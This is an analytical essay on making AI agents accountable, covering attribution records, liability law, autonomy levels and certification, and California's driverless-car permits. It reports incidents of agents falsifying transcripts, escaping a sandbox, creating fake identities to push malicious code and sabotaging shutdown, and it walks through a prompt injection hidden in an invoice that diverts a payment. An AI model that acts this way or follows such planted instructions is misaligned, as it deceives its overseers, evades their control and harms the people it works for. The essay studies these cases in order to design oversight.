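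Small measurement errors could also reverse the verdict. In the worked example, 0.72 exceeds the threshold by only 0.053, so an error of 0.04 in each measure could be enough. The paper therefore recommends a safety margin. If each measure could be wrong by 0.05, the hospital should treat any product above 0.567 as too high, including the 0.64 case in the table.

Tibebu and Shemtaga expect companies to read the size of the smallest loop off a map of who influences whom. This should be easy if the map is complete, but agents can create connections that nobody has mapped, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board.

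### Responsibility without foresight

The shortfall disappears if responsibility can exceed the limits of foresight. The hospital could then assign a third of the responsibility to each party. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a less arbitrary method using *Shapley values*, a tool from game theory. The method considers every order in which the parties could join and gives each party the average difference it makes by joining. If harm occurs only when all three go along with a decision, whoever joins last makes the whole difference. Each party is last in two of the six orders, so each bears a third of the responsibility.

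These shares always add up to the whole effect, but they may be unfair. A doctor who could not have known what the AI agents would do still bears a third, which comes close to the "moral crumple zone" that Naito described. The foreseeability bound protects people from such blame, which is a good reason to keep it for moral blame. Compensation is different because strict, vicarious and joint liability can already make parties pay for harm they neither foresaw nor caused alone.

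Completeness is also open to question. If two factories each release enough poison to kill all the fish in a river, each seems fully responsible, which would make the total 2. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider allowing a total below 1. Accepting 0.84 in the example would raise the threshold to 0.72, so the more autonomous agents would narrowly pass. Tibebu and Shemtaga regard the missing 0.16 as a failure of governance and cite Bovens in support. But Bovens's three conditions for accountability don't require dividing responsibility into shares. A hospital can explain the whole outcome and face the consequences, even if nobody can say what fraction was the doctor's fault.

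Tibebu and Shemtaga think that traditions which hold groups responsible, such as Ubuntu ethics, avoid the impossibility because they would require only the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. This change alone would not be enough, because the paper assumes that a party with no effect on an outcome also has no foresight of it, so the foreseeability bound would still give that party no share. The result depends much more on this bound than on attributability. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces the problem of responsibility gaps to how people think about responsibility, not to advanced technology, which seems right for this theorem.

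### Do systems without loops stay assignable?

The paper claims that responsibility can still be assigned at any level of autonomy if influence runs in only one direction. Its example is a group of elected officials who review drafts and summaries from AI systems, which receive no feedback from the officials during the same decision. Whether this arrangement counts as a loop depends on the period considered. If the officials' corrections shape next week's drafts, there is a loop over a month but not within a day.

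The surgeon's case contradicts the claim, because it involves neither a loop nor an AI system. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, provide further counterexamples under a different definition. They count someone as responsible for an outcome if that person could at some point have guaranteed a different outcome. Several people can be responsible at once, and nobody has to calculate each person's share of responsibility.

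One of their examples is the launch procedure for American nuclear missiles, in which the president gives the order and two officers then turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, since each could have prevented it. If the president fails to order a retaliatory launch after an attack, nobody is responsible under this definition. The president could not have guaranteed a launch because either officer might have refused, and the officers could not have launched without the order.

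An AI system that proposes treatments for a doctor to approve can leave the same gap. If the AI never proposed the treatment that would have saved a patient, the doctor could not have approved it. The AI could not have guaranteed the treatment either, since the doctor might have rejected it. Influence runs only from the AI to the doctor, so the gap arises without a loop.

Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone knows what has happened so far, a decision process has no such gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that whatever course the decision takes, at some point one party could settle the outcome either way. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves a related result, that any process that never lets responsibility diffuse must also be an elected dictatorship. In the hospital, a doctor who could order treatments without waiting for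 the AI's proposal would close the gap. This is a useful standard for human oversight, but a process can meet it by giving the doctor the power to decide, even if the doctor has too little time to use that power well.

The theorem's arithmetic holds. If no party's share of responsibility may exceed its foresight, and the parties' foresight adds up to less than 1, some responsibility must remain unassigned. AI agents may make this more common by making outcomes harder to foresee, but the proof does not establish the level of autonomy at which it happens. The point about feedback also holds, because parties who keep adjusting to one another produce effects that cannot be attributed to any one of them. In systems without feedback loops, investigators will usually find it easier to trace who did what, but somebody still has to decide who is responsible for the result.

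Tibebu and Shemtaga want organisations to use the threshold as a ceiling on autonomy when they design a system. Given the errors in the proof, a company should not treat a score below 1 − 1/*n* as evidence that its system is governable. It would do better to name, before deployment, a party that will answer for everything the loop does. Champagne recommends something similar, arguing that companies will put safety first only if they publicly accept real consequences for any resulting harm.

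## Keeping agents' actions attributable: Singapore's framework for AI agents

A company can answer for everything its agents do only if it can find out which agent did what, and on whose instructions. Singapore has published unusually detailed advice on how to do this in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. Version 1.5, the current text, is dated 20 May and was updated on 5 June. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the launch announcement from the digital ministry (MDDI), presents the framework as the first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy AI agents.

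### What the framework asks for

IMDA starts with limits that a company can build in before an agent does any work. It says the company should ask how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it, then give the agent only the tools and data it needs. IMDA prefers using software to block an action over instructing the agent not to take it, because an agent may ignore its instructions but can't use a payment system it has no access to. At the drug company MSD, for example, agents built into purchased software can by default act only inside their vendor's system.

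The company should then decide who is responsible for what. The accounting firm PwC Singapore uses agents to draft internal reports. One person is responsible for whether the use is appropriate, the technical team maintains the safeguards, and the staff who use a draft must check it. When a company buys an agent, the contract should assign these duties. IMDA also wants a person to approve irreversible actions, including payments. To see whether reviewers have begun approving actions automatically, the company should track how often they overrule the agent and how long they take.

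The technical advice is to test agents separately and together, release them gradually and monitor them afterwards. If an action needs approval and nobody is available to give it, the software should block the action. Users should know what an agent can do and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents also need enough training to keep their basic skills.

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that complying with the framework is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Contract and data-protection law, for example, bind a company whether or not it follows the framework. A court might also treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

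To keep agents governable, the framework limits their permissions rather than their number. It gives no figure for how much permission is too much, and the company that deploys the agents must enforce the limits itself. When an agent reaches a limit, the company's software should block the action or ask a person.

### Telling people and agents apart

An investigator needs to tell a person's actions from a machine's, one agent's actions from another's, and the actions of whoever delegated a task from those of whoever carried it out, and each of these distinctions requires its own kind of record.

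- **Person and machine.** An agent should have its own identifier instead of using an employee's login. IMDA wants identifiers that others can verify cryptographically. In a typical design, the agent signs its messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. The record should also say whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user.
- **Agent and agent.** Every agent needs a unique identifier from a central register. The register also tells the company how many agents it has and which ones it no longer needs.
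- **Delegator and delegate.** IMDA says that an agent's permissions should be narrow, temporary and non-transferable, and that a person shouldn't give an agent more authority than the person has. If the same rule applies all the way down, a main agent can't lend its credential (the digital key that proves its authority) to a sub-agent. The sub-agent needs a new credential that permits less.

Existing login technology can record a delegation. OAuth Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, distinguishes between impersonation, where a service can't tell the delegate from the delegator, and delegation, where the credential identifies both. The credential will identify both only if a company chooses delegation and the services it uses support it.

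Each identifier also needs an owner. IMDA would accept a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A supervising agent isn't enough on its own, because it can't answer to a court or a regulator. A department is better, but its members can still blame one another. The chain of ownership should end with a named person who has the authority to change or stop the agent.

These records are useful only if nobody can secretly change them. In one common design for a tamper-resistant log, each entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody alters entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Somebody who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so the company should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere. Even then, an unaltered entry may have been false from the start. OpenAI's agents falsified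 some of their own transcripts, so software that the agents can't control should write the log.

### Following one payment

Suppose an accounts manager is authorised to approve payments of up to S$10,000. She asks her company's main agent to pay a printer's invoice for S$4,200. The main agent has a checking agent compare the invoice with the order and a payment agent send the money.

| Step | Permission given | Record needed |
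|---|---|---|
| Manager instructs main agent | Pay this invoice today, up to S$5,000 | Her identity and limit, the instruction, the main agent's identifier |
| Main agent instructs checking agent | Read the invoice, the order and the printer's file | Both identifiers, the task, the permission behind it |
| Checking agent reports | None | Documents read, result, source of the bank details |
| Main agent instructs payment agent | Send S$4,200 to one account, once | Both identifiers, amount, account, the report relied on |
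| Manager approves and payment agent pays | One payment | What she saw, her approval, the payment agent's identifier, the bank's reference |

Now suppose a fraudster has added hidden instructions to the invoice, telling AI agents to use a new bank account. The checking agent copies the new account number into its report, the manager approves the payment, and the money goes to the fraudster.

With these records, an investigator can see that the account number came from the invoice and didn't match the printer's file. The payment agent did what its permission allowed. The fault lies in the checking step, and with whoever let that agent take bank details from an invoice. Without the records, the company might know only that S$4,200 had gone to a stranger through the manager's login.

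The chain of attribution probably breaks most easily when the main agent hands work to its sub-agents. IMDA says current authentication systems are usually designed for a single person and have difficulty when agents create sub-agents. If both sub-agents use the main agent's credential, all three look the same in the log.

Attribution can also fail at the bank, which may record the login but not which agent used it. It can fail in messages between agents too, because a sub-agent can pass on an account number without its source. IMDA recommends messages with a fixed structure instead of free text. If the report had a required field for the source of the bank details, ordinary software could have rejected any account that wasn't in the printer's file.

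Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, applies stricter controls to its payroll agent. Each month, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks and logs anything outside those limits. The agent never sees salaries or account numbers.

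An error within the limits could still get through. If salaries come to S$500,000 and the director adds a 4 per cent margin, the agent could overpay by S$20,000 without exceeding the ceiling, although the limits on individual claims might catch part of it. The case also involves only one agent, so it doesn't show whether records would remain intact if the agent handed work to sub-agents.

### How identifiable deployed agents are

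The evidence is thin. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which reviewed thirty deployed agents and found no public information on 135 of 240 safety-related points. For 25 of the agents, the developers had published no results of internal safety tests. These figures measure what developers disclose, so a secretive developer's agents could still carry good identifiers. But they suggest that an outsider who has identified an agent will often learn little about how it works.

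Incidents provide more direct evidence. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 created several fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, the model altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could likewise have passed as real users.

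An identifier therefore works best for agents that stay within the system that issued it. Online services could refuse agents without one, but an agent with a stolen password may look just like the password's owner. So Singapore's advice will probably help a company investigate its own agents more than it will help a victim identify somebody else's.

### Who pays when nobody foresaw the harm

Even when everyone knows whose agents caused harm, it may be unclear who is responsible. Fourie notes that nobody has attributed the unauthorised actions in recent OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to either company as a whole or to individual developers. Fourie also discusses whether the law might one day treat an AI system as a legal agent in its own right. But Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that accountability requires a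 party that responds to penalties. A fine has little effect on a purchasing agent that owns nothing, so in practice a person or a company has to pay it.

The Accountability Horizon theorem capped each party's responsibility at what it could foresee. The law often assigns responsibility without such a cap:

- **Strict liability** makes a party pay for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. Manufacturers of defective products are the usual example.
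- **Vicarious liability** makes one party pay for another's wrongdoing because of their relationship, as when a delivery company pays for an accident that its driver caused at work. It doesn't fit AI agents neatly, because an agent isn't legally an employee and can't be negligent in the ordinary sense. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis has argued in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) for treating algorithms like employees for this purpose.
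- **Joint and several liability** lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of several liable parties. If three companies are liable for an injury worth €90,000, the victim can claim all of it from one, which can then seek contributions from the others. If one of them is bankrupt, the others bear the loss instead of the victim.

Under joint and several liability, a victim doesn't have to work out each company's share of the responsibility. The companies still have to divide the cost among themselves, and good delegation records would help them do so. But the doctrine applies only to parties that are already liable for some other reason, so it can't help a victim who doesn't know whose agent caused the harm.

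In the payment example, the company still owes the printer S$4,200 under ordinary contract law, and the printer doesn't have to show which agent failed or whether anyone could have foreseen the failure.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, including AI systems, by expressly treating it as a product. Member states must transpose the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will cover products that reach the market after that date. A victim still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. If several companies are liable for the same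 damage, they are jointly and severally liable.

The directive also covers some harm from systems that change after sale. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer can't escape liability by saying that a defect appeared later if an update under its control caused the defect. But it may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. Foresight can therefore still matter, although the manufacturer's own knowledge is not the test.

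The directive would not cover the fraudulent payment, because it compensates individuals for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not companies for lost money. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped with some claims outside the product rules. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's own rules.

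The EU's AI Act divides duties among the companies that develop a model, build a system from it and deploy that system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that this doesn't adequately solve the "many hands" problem, in which responsibility becomes fragmented because so many organisations contribute to an outcome. The Act relies on providers passing information along the chain, and agents widen the gaps in what each company knows. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk category, to which most of the Act's substantive duties apply.

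### Blame without control

A named owner can easily become a scapegoat. In the payment example, the approval request may have said only "Pay S$4,200 to the printer". The manager would have had no reason to suspect that the account was new, but the log shows that she approved the payment. Even if the log is perfect, her company could use it to blame her for the loss, though she had the least chance of preventing it.

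This is the danger in Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone", which protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator. Perez cites Ben Green's study of forty-one policies requiring human oversight, which concluded that the policies legitimise algorithms through checks that people can't perform. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* gives the example of Cigna, a US health insurer whose doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied in batches.

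Schmitz and Bryson reply that such failures aren't inevitable when organisations use AI. They argue that organisations' own design decisions create "ethics sinks", structures in which responsibility disappears. They want organisations to keep lines of human accountability clear and just, and to make sure that people who work with AI can check that it is working correctly. For the manager, this would mean an approval screen that compared the new account with the old one, and enough time to phone the printer.

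A better design could avoid the problem, but that doesn't show that companies will pay for one. Tracking reviewers' decisions, as Singapore suggests, would help detect rubber-stamping, although reviewers might also rarely overrule an agent because it is usually right. I think a better test is whether the named person can pause the agent without asking permission or being punished for the delay. If not, the company should name someone more senior.

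### Traceable but unexplained

A log may show that the checking agent chose the fraudster's account but not why. Many agents write out their reasoning, but IMDA warns that this reasoning may not faithfully explain what they did.

The company can still learn a lot by running the checking agent a hundred times on the original invoice and a hundred times on a copy without the hidden text. If the agent picked the wrong account 80 times with the text and never without it, the text would almost certainly be the cause. The agent's written reasoning can also provide clues. When Google and the Singapore government tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance, it often included unnecessary personal details. Its reasoning suggested that it sometimes considered them relevant or assumed it had to include everything, which gave the testers something specific to fix.

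When a payment is misdirected, knowing the cause is usually enough. Somebody who has lost a benefit or been refused medical treatment also needs a reason they can dispute. Similarly, Stanford Law School measures accountability partly by whether the affected person can contest a decision and get it corrected. If an organisation can trace a refusal but can't justify it, a person should make the decision again.

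### Identified but still running

Knowing which agent is causing harm doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop it. Perez argues that control over agents is divided among many companies and that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. If the company in the payment example cancels the main agent's credential, the payment agent can keep using its own unless the software also cancels every credential derived from the first. Canceling credentials also doesn't recover money that has already left the bank.

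Perez analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of them. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, the missing element was mostly technical for agents and mostly legal or institutional for harms such as deepfakes and fraud. Two language models coded the incidents, which came from a public database that is probably not representative, so the 80 per cent figure isn't an estimate of how often stopping an agent would fail. Stops were more common for more autonomous systems.

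Only seven of the forty governance instruments that Perez surveyed contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may start again.

Operators can stop AI systems more precisely when they can identify the users or agents involved. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A company with separate credentials for each agent could stop the faulty checking agent and leave the others working.

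Whoever gives the order also needs to be identifiable. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. If agents obey stop commands without checking who sent them, an attacker can use those commands to shut them down.

An agent might also resist being stopped. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, although a benchmark with more realistic situations found resistance to shutdown at about 16 per cent. Perez proposes putting the stop outside the model. A model can only issue a request to send an email or make a payment, and ordinary software has to carry it out, so cancelling the software's credential works even if the model resists. This is a good reason to give every agent its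 own credential. Cancelling that credential fails if the agent has stolen someone else's, as happened at Hugging Face, so Perez wants the law to require means of stopping an agent at several points, including emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on.

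## Graduated autonomy: levels for AI agents and permits for driverless cars

Singapore's framework calls for companies to limit what their agents may do, but each company decides how strict the limits are. One way to set them is graduated autonomy, in which an agent must qualify for each increase in independence. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several scales for rating the autonomy of AI agents, but these remain mostly theoretical. California has regulated self-driving cars in steps for longer, and in 2023 it moved a company back to a lower step.

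### Levels defined by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to work without involving its user. The paper treats this as a design choice, separate from ability. A simple agent that runs calculations all day with nobody watching has more autonomy than a very capable one that must ask before every action.

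Their five levels describe the user's role. They compare the levels by imagining the same agent at each one. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and its user wants a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans the work | The user controls everything |
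| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the tasks with the user | Edit the plan or take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Does most of the work and asks for advice on topics and sources | Comment, pause the agent or request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only for passwords, missing access or a sign-off | Approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report and works around any obstacle | Read the log or switch the agent off |

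An observer at level 5 can still see what the agent is doing and stop it, but can no longer correct it. An approver at level 4 can still make some corrections if they pay attention. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will rubber-stamp requests, and that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier ones. A level 4 agent can therefore come to operate much like a level 5 agent without any change to its design.

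### Certificates and how to test for a level

Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A government agency, a nonprofit or a company would issue them. The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

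Certificates could correct a weakness in companies' safety tests, which often measure whether an agent can complete a dangerous task alone. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself and another can do so once a user clicks "approve". A pass-or-fail test would flag only the first, although the two are about equally risky.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of the required success rate, a tester repeats the tasks with approvals, then with advice, and so on. The least help the agent needs to reach the required rate determines its level. If that rate is 90 per cent, for example, an agent that scores 60 per cent alone, 70 per cent with approvals and 92 per cent with advice is at level 3.

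This procedure is flawed because it measures how much help an agent needs rather than how much help it waits for before acting. An overconfident agent that never asks for advice and often fails could also be placed at level 3, even though in real use it would keep acting without consulting anyone. Testers could fix this by also counting how often the agent acts when it should have asked.

A certificate wouldn't stop anyone from running an agent above its level. Customers, insurers or a regulator would have to insist on it.

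### Rating permission apart from capability

At ExxonMobil, reviewers give each AI system two ratings. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe capability levels from C1, a tool that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. The permission levels run from A1 to A5:

- **A1, "hands on".** A person starts each small task and corrects any mistake.
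- **A2, "instructions on".** The system gives advice, and people carry out every action.
- **A3, "eyes on".** The system acts under supervision. A person approves its actions, or the company must be able to reverse them or limit the damage.
- **A4, "mind on".** People set the goals and constraints but don't approve individual steps.
- **A5, "mind off".** People set policies, and the system makes the decisions.

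A system's capability level sets the highest permission level that reviewers can consider, so a C4 system can receive at most A4. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they consider lower levels, and if even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Its individual agents are rated C3, but reviewers rated the whole system C4. Together, the agents can take a request to "find and fix" a gap, diagnose the cause and start the repair. Rating the combination is sensible, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The company limits the system to A3 because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other systems that use the data.

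Another system answers questions about oil wells for engineers, who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of A3 but only gives advice. Nobody can check its answers against an independent record, and if workers install the wrong equipment down a well, they can't undo the mistake.

Reversibility is harder to judge than these cases suggest. Zheng and colleagues count the data repairs as reversible but warn that a bad repair may silently damage the data. If nobody notices for six months, people will already have acted on the wrong figures. The company also sets its own limits and can lift them. Zheng and colleagues have not yet published results on how well the levels work.

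### Ceilings on measured agency

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes that regulators limit agency, which it treats as a property inside the model. It divides agency into *preference rigidity* (how firmly the model keeps its own preferences from task to task), *independent operation* (how far it proceeds without asking) and *goal persistence* (how hard it keeps trying after setbacks).

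They would measure each part with a probe, a simple statistical detector trained to recognise a pattern in the numbers a model computes as it works. A second probe would supply a direction in which to push those numbers:

**h ← h + αv**

Here *h* is the model's internal activity, *v* is the direction linked to a trait such as persistence, and *α* is how far the activity is pushed in that direction. Software would adjust *α* until the detector's reading reached a target between −1 and 1. An operator could then raise or lower the model's persistence.

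With such a measure, regulators could require tests before release, set lower limits for sensitive fields, and ban any agent above a fixed ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher scores.

A ceiling of this kind would be easier to enforce than a rule about adequate supervision, because an inspector could compare two numbers. But Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and give no figure for the ceiling. A good ceiling may also be hard to set. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they rarely gave up, and customers pay for that persistence. Like a capability threshold, the ceiling also would not account for scale.

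### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) was written at Hugging Face about a year and a half before the attack on the company. It sets out a scale of autonomy based on who controls the program. At the lowest level, a model only produces text. Higher up, it chooses between paths, then chooses tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. A fully autonomous agent also writes and runs new code.

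Up to the fourth level, developers decide what code exists, so they can, for instance, block contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can cause breaches that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues examined how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, using research, news and companies' marketing. They found that greater autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient, but that risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people give up control. They found many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit from full autonomy, so they favour agents that leave people some control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position.

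The paper's historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the warning systems and discovered the error. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it is of little use in judging agents that write reports.

Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help us understand human intelligence, compensate for human error, or solve problems such as hunger and climate change. None of these obviously requires giving up control, since an AI system can work on climate change while people keep the power to overrule it. Feng and colleagues argue more convincingly that people sometimes make the result worse, for example when the information is too complex for them to follow. They suspect that level 5 is too risky in most cases but think careful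 development may be justified in a closed environment, so the disagreement is over a few exceptions.

The definition of full autonomy causes more trouble, because coding agents now write and run code at many companies, and Mitchell and colleagues' scale would class them as fully autonomous even if a person reviewed every change. The paper also describes full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exempt an agent confined to a sandbox. But that exemption would apply only as long as the sandbox held, and OpenAI's agents got out of theirs.

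### One agent on every scale

A single scale can hide important differences between agents. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) therefore rate autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately. Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change and how much its environment matters to people. They rate both AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools 3 out of 5 for autonomy, but AlphaGo gets only 1 for efficacy because it can affect only the board game Go, while Claude gets 3. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for both autonomy and efficacy but only 2 for generality, because it only drives.

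When an agent is rated on several dimensions, an average can hide a serious risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and access to sensitive data. An agent with eleven 1s and one 3 averages 1.17, which looks safe. The framework puts any agent with a 3 in the high-risk tier, so a low average can't hide the risk. But many ordinary agents will score a 3 on at least one dimension, and a tier that includes most agents won't help a company decide which to watch first.

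The next table rates the research agent in Feng and colleagues' example, which operates at level 4. The other ratings are estimates based on each scale's definitions.

| Scale | Likely rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 | The user only approves |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | C4 | It can plan and complete a report from a goal |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | A3 or A4 | A3 if someone supervises its steps, otherwise A4 |
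| Boddy and Joseph | Three unknown scores | Nobody has built the probes |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fully autonomous | It writes and runs code |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy 3, efficacy 3, goal complexity 4, generality 3 | It resembles Claude with tools |
| Liu and colleagues | High risk | It can reach outside systems |

Mitchell and colleagues would oppose building this agent if its code runs without firm constraints, while ExxonMobil's reviewers might approve it under supervision. A customer would learn very little from a certificate that gave only "level 4". The certificate would also need to list the agent's tools, environment and access. Feng and colleagues' version partly does this by tying the level to them. None of these scales directly rates how many copies are running, so a certificate would also need to limit the number of copies.

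### California's three permits

California began with permits for testing self-driving cars with a trained driver at the wheel. According to Autoblog (2014), a manufacturer had to register every car and driver, put the drivers through a defensive driving course and take out $5 million of insurance. The permit lasted a year. The *Adopted Regulatory Text* of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also required reports of collisions and of disengagements, when a car leaves autonomous mode.

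In 2018 the DMV approved rules for testing without a driver and for deployment, or public use. PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018) lists the evidence the DMV required, much of which was the manufacturer's own certification. The manufacturer had to certify that it had tested the vehicle and was satisfied that it was safe, that the vehicle met industry standards against cyberattacks, and, if there was no driver, that a remote operator could communicate with it. It also had to submit a plan for dealing with the police.

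So even the top step isn't full autonomy in the sense that worries Mitchell and colleagues, because people can still reach a driverless car from outside when no one is at the wheel.

### What Cruise did not tell the regulator

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, held all three permits in October 2023. On the evening of 2 October, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which braked hard but ran over her and stopped. The vehicle then tried to pull over with her still underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

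Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV found out from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. Bloomberg's *California Suspends Cruise’s Robotaxi Permit in Blow to GM* (2023) reports that Cruise said it had shown officials the video several times.

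On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the car's second movement suggested Cruise vehicles might not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian, and that Cruise, by leaving that movement out, had made it harder for the DMV to judge the vehicles' safety. Cruise could continue testing with a safety driver, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

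The DMV's order against Cruise shows how demotion should work in a system of graduated autonomy. The DMV didn't need Cruise's agreement, and a request for a hearing would not have delayed the order. Cruise was moved back to a level at which a person could take over, with no fixed end date. It had to show that it had corrected the problems before it could return to the higher level.

But the DMV took three weeks to act, and it relied on another agency for the most important fact. A regulator that grants independence based on a company's evidence has to find out when that evidence is incomplete. Whoever issues certificates for AI agents would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because an agent inside a company's computers often has no witnesses, unlike a car on a public street.

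### The rules since April 2026

California's DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. Some took effect immediately, and others are being phased in. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for deployment. Each stage requires 50,000 miles of testing, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The manufacturer also needs a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

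The heavy-vehicle figure applies to trucks that California previously barred. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that anyone who drives a vehicle remotely now needs a special permit, while people who only assist it remotely need an ordinary driving licence. Robotaxi companies must also meet the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new rules did not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

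Several of the rules are about keeping control of the cars after deployment. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. If officials close off an area, the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. Police can issue a notice when a car breaks a traffic law. Companies must also report system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking.

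The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. This lets it respond to a smaller problem without taking every driverless car off the road. A cap on fleet size also directly limits expansion, and the regulator enforces it rather than the company. The announcement gives no figure for how many cars are too many. The DMV can set a limit when it judges that public safety requires one.

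### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a company has tested an agent on 3,000 tasks without a single failure and wants to let it work alone. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

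**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

For 3,000 tasks, *p* is about 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent means one failure every ten days at 100 actions a day, but 1,000 failures a day at a million. The same rate can therefore be acceptable for the smaller deployment but not for the larger one.

If the company will accept ten failures a day at the larger scale, the failure rate can't exceed 1 in 100,000. To show this, the company needs 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 474,000 in total.

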